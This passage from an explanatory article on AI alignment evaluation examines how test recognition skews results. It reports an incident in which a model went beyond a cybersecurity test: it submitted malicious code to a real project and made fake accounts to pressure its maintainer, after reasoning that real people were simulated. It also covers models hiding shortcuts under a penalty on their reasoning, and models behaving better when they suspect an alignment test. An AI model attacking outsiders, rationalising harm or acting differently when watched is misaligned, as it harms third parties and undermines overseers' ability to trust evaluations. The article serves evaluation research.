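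In a comparable run without the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty made the model stop mentioning shortcuts, though it doesn't show why the model took more of them. The penalty had this effect because training rewarded the model for what it wrote, as Goodhart's law would suggest. Reading the transcripts alone would not have changed the model. Google cites this result as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

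### An attack on a real developer

In July 2026 AISI gave Mythos 5 a challenge to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The attack did no real-world harm, according to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

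In its reasoning, the model called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. It was in a test, but those people were not part of it.

Test recognition can bias results in either direction. A model that believes its victims are simulated may attack them more readily than it would in ordinary use, which makes the test overstate the danger. A model that suspects its alignment is being tested may behave better than usual, which makes the test understate it. An evaluator who knows only that the model recognised a test can't tell which way to correct the result.

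### Telling the model that the target was real

Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the incident with simulated tools to find out whether the model's statements about simulation explained the attack. During a long task, software periodically condenses the earlier transcript into a summary, and the model works from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and corrected wording that described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, or that the model was on the real internet. Some copies of the model continued the task from the edited summary, while others answered questions about the situation.

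After about four added statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16 statements, the copies that continued the task also continued the attack or prepared another in all 25 runs. When the researchers added a section telling the model not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The statements changed what the model said about the attack but not how often it attacked. If a mistaken belief had been the main cause, correcting it should have made some difference. The belief is therefore a poor excuse for the attack, but the experiment doesn't quite rule it out as a cause. Some copies kept asserting that the maintainer was simulated despite the corrections, and the model may have noticed that the tools in the replay really were simulated.

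The intention to attack could also have produced the belief. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, 90% of Mythos 5's answers cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the project was staged, but many human programmers use such files. In 12% of answers, the model treated the correct date, 2026, as evidence of a simulation. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. The model also gave that answer more often as it got further into the task, though the evidence didn't support it. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but they lacked the training data to check.

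Six of the seven models in their main comparison frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. The gap between answers and behaviour depended partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked instead whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in only three models.

### Why newer models seemed to behave better

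The researchers also tested eight models in 100 other simulated scenarios. Each scenario gave the model a cybersecurity challenge and a chance to attack an outsider who had no part in it.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that its tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Under 10% |
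| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Under 10% |

(The last column comes from a separate set of 100 runs for Mythos 5 and Opus 5.)

The figures for GPT-6 Astra are particularly hard to interpret because it usually stated, correctly, that its tool results were fabricated. Its attacks may therefore be weak evidence of what it would do on the real internet, but they were still outside the scope of its task.

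Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 hardly ever tried to deliver malicious code, but they were also much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect an alignment test, both in their reasoning and when asked afterwards. Anthropic may have made them better behaved, or they may have held back because they recognised the test and would act much as Mythos 5 did if they took the situation for ordinary work. As with the 60% vaccination rate, both explanations fit the results, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently choose between them.

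Some simple arithmetic narrows the possibilities. If a model never attacks when it recognises a test, then

attack rate in the test = share of runs it does not recognise × attack rate in those runs.

Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in one run out of 300, compared with 60% of runs for Mythos 5. If Mythos 5.1 still did so in 60% of the runs it didn't recognise as tests, it must have recognised more than 99% of all runs. That would be remarkably reliable, so recognition probably doesn't account for the whole improvement. But if the rate in unrecognised runs was 3%, the model need only have recognised about 89% of runs, and a 3% attack rate would still be alarming in a model that millions of people use. The calculation also treats recognition as all or nothing, but a faint suspicion might be enough to make a model cautious.

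More runs would not show whether Opus 5.5 is safe in ordinary use. It made no attacks in 300 runs, so its true attack rate in these scenarios is probably below 1%. With none in 30,000, the rate would probably be below 0.01%. But both figures describe Y(1), and a model that recognises the scenarios could have an attack rate near zero in all of them and still be unsafe in ordinary use.

Looking only at runs in which the model never mentions a test isn't enough either, because models don't always mention what influences them. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers added hints about the answer to questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint only 25% of the time. Not mentioning a test is similarly weak evidence that the model didn't recognise it.

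A mention doesn't prove that recognition changed the model's behaviour, either. A model may write "this might be a test" and then do what it would have done anyway. Mentions may also be more common in runs where the model comes close to an attack, since those give it more reason to wonder what is going on. Comparing runs with and without a mention would then partly mean comparing different situations.

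### Changing what the model believes

Researchers can avoid this problem by changing what a model believes about its situation while keeping the task the same. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Bronson Schoen and colleagues, 2025) altered how strongly OpenAI models' written reasoning treated the situation as an alignment test. Recognising a test made the models less likely to misbehave covertly, and not recognising one made them more likely to. This is much better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation between mentions of testing and good behaviour, though it comes from older models.

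For the Sonnet 4.5 system card, Anthropic's researchers found patterns of activity inside the model associated with recognising a test and suppressed them. In some cases the model then misbehaved more, though roughly no more than earlier Claude models did. Suppressing such a pattern may also weaken something else, such as general caution. One way to check is to disturb the model's activity by the same amount in random directions and see whether that has the same effect.

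A less invasive approach is to add realistic details, such as plausible file histories, to a random half of the runs. Suppose this lowers the share of runs in which the model recognises the test from 60% to 20%, and raises the attack rate from 4% to 12%. By the same reasoning that Treurniet used with the farmers' lottery, recognition reduces the attack rate by 8 ÷ 0.4, or 20 percentage points, in the runs where the details prevent recognition. This assumes that the details affect behaviour only by making the test harder to recognise. The statements in the AISI replay would not meet that condition, because besides making the situation seem real, they added the information that a person could get hurt.

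The calculation also needs a trustworthy measure of recognition. If making the test more realistic doesn't change the attack rate, the model may behave the same way whether or not it recognises a test, or it may have recognised the more realistic version too. Telling a model "this is not a test" could make it suspect one, since people rarely say so when they ask for help with real work.

Even a successful experiment of this kind measures the effect of recognition only in the scenarios it uses. To estimate Y(0), researchers must also assume that a model that does not recognise a test behaves as it would in ordinary use. This assumption is more plausible when the scenarios closely resemble real work.

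Evaluators can check the assumption against records of what models have done outside deliberate alignment tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for signs that a model had reached the internet and attacked real systems. The search covered about 481 million transcripts, mostly from the company's own testing and training. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found four serious incidents. In all four, the developers of the exercise had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to real systems.

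A similar search of ordinary use would come closer to Y(0), because nobody would have staged the situations. It would work best for common behaviour, such as taking shortcuts in programming. Few users ask a model to break into a network with its safeguards off, so evaluators will still need to stage situations to test for behaviour like the attack on the maintainer.
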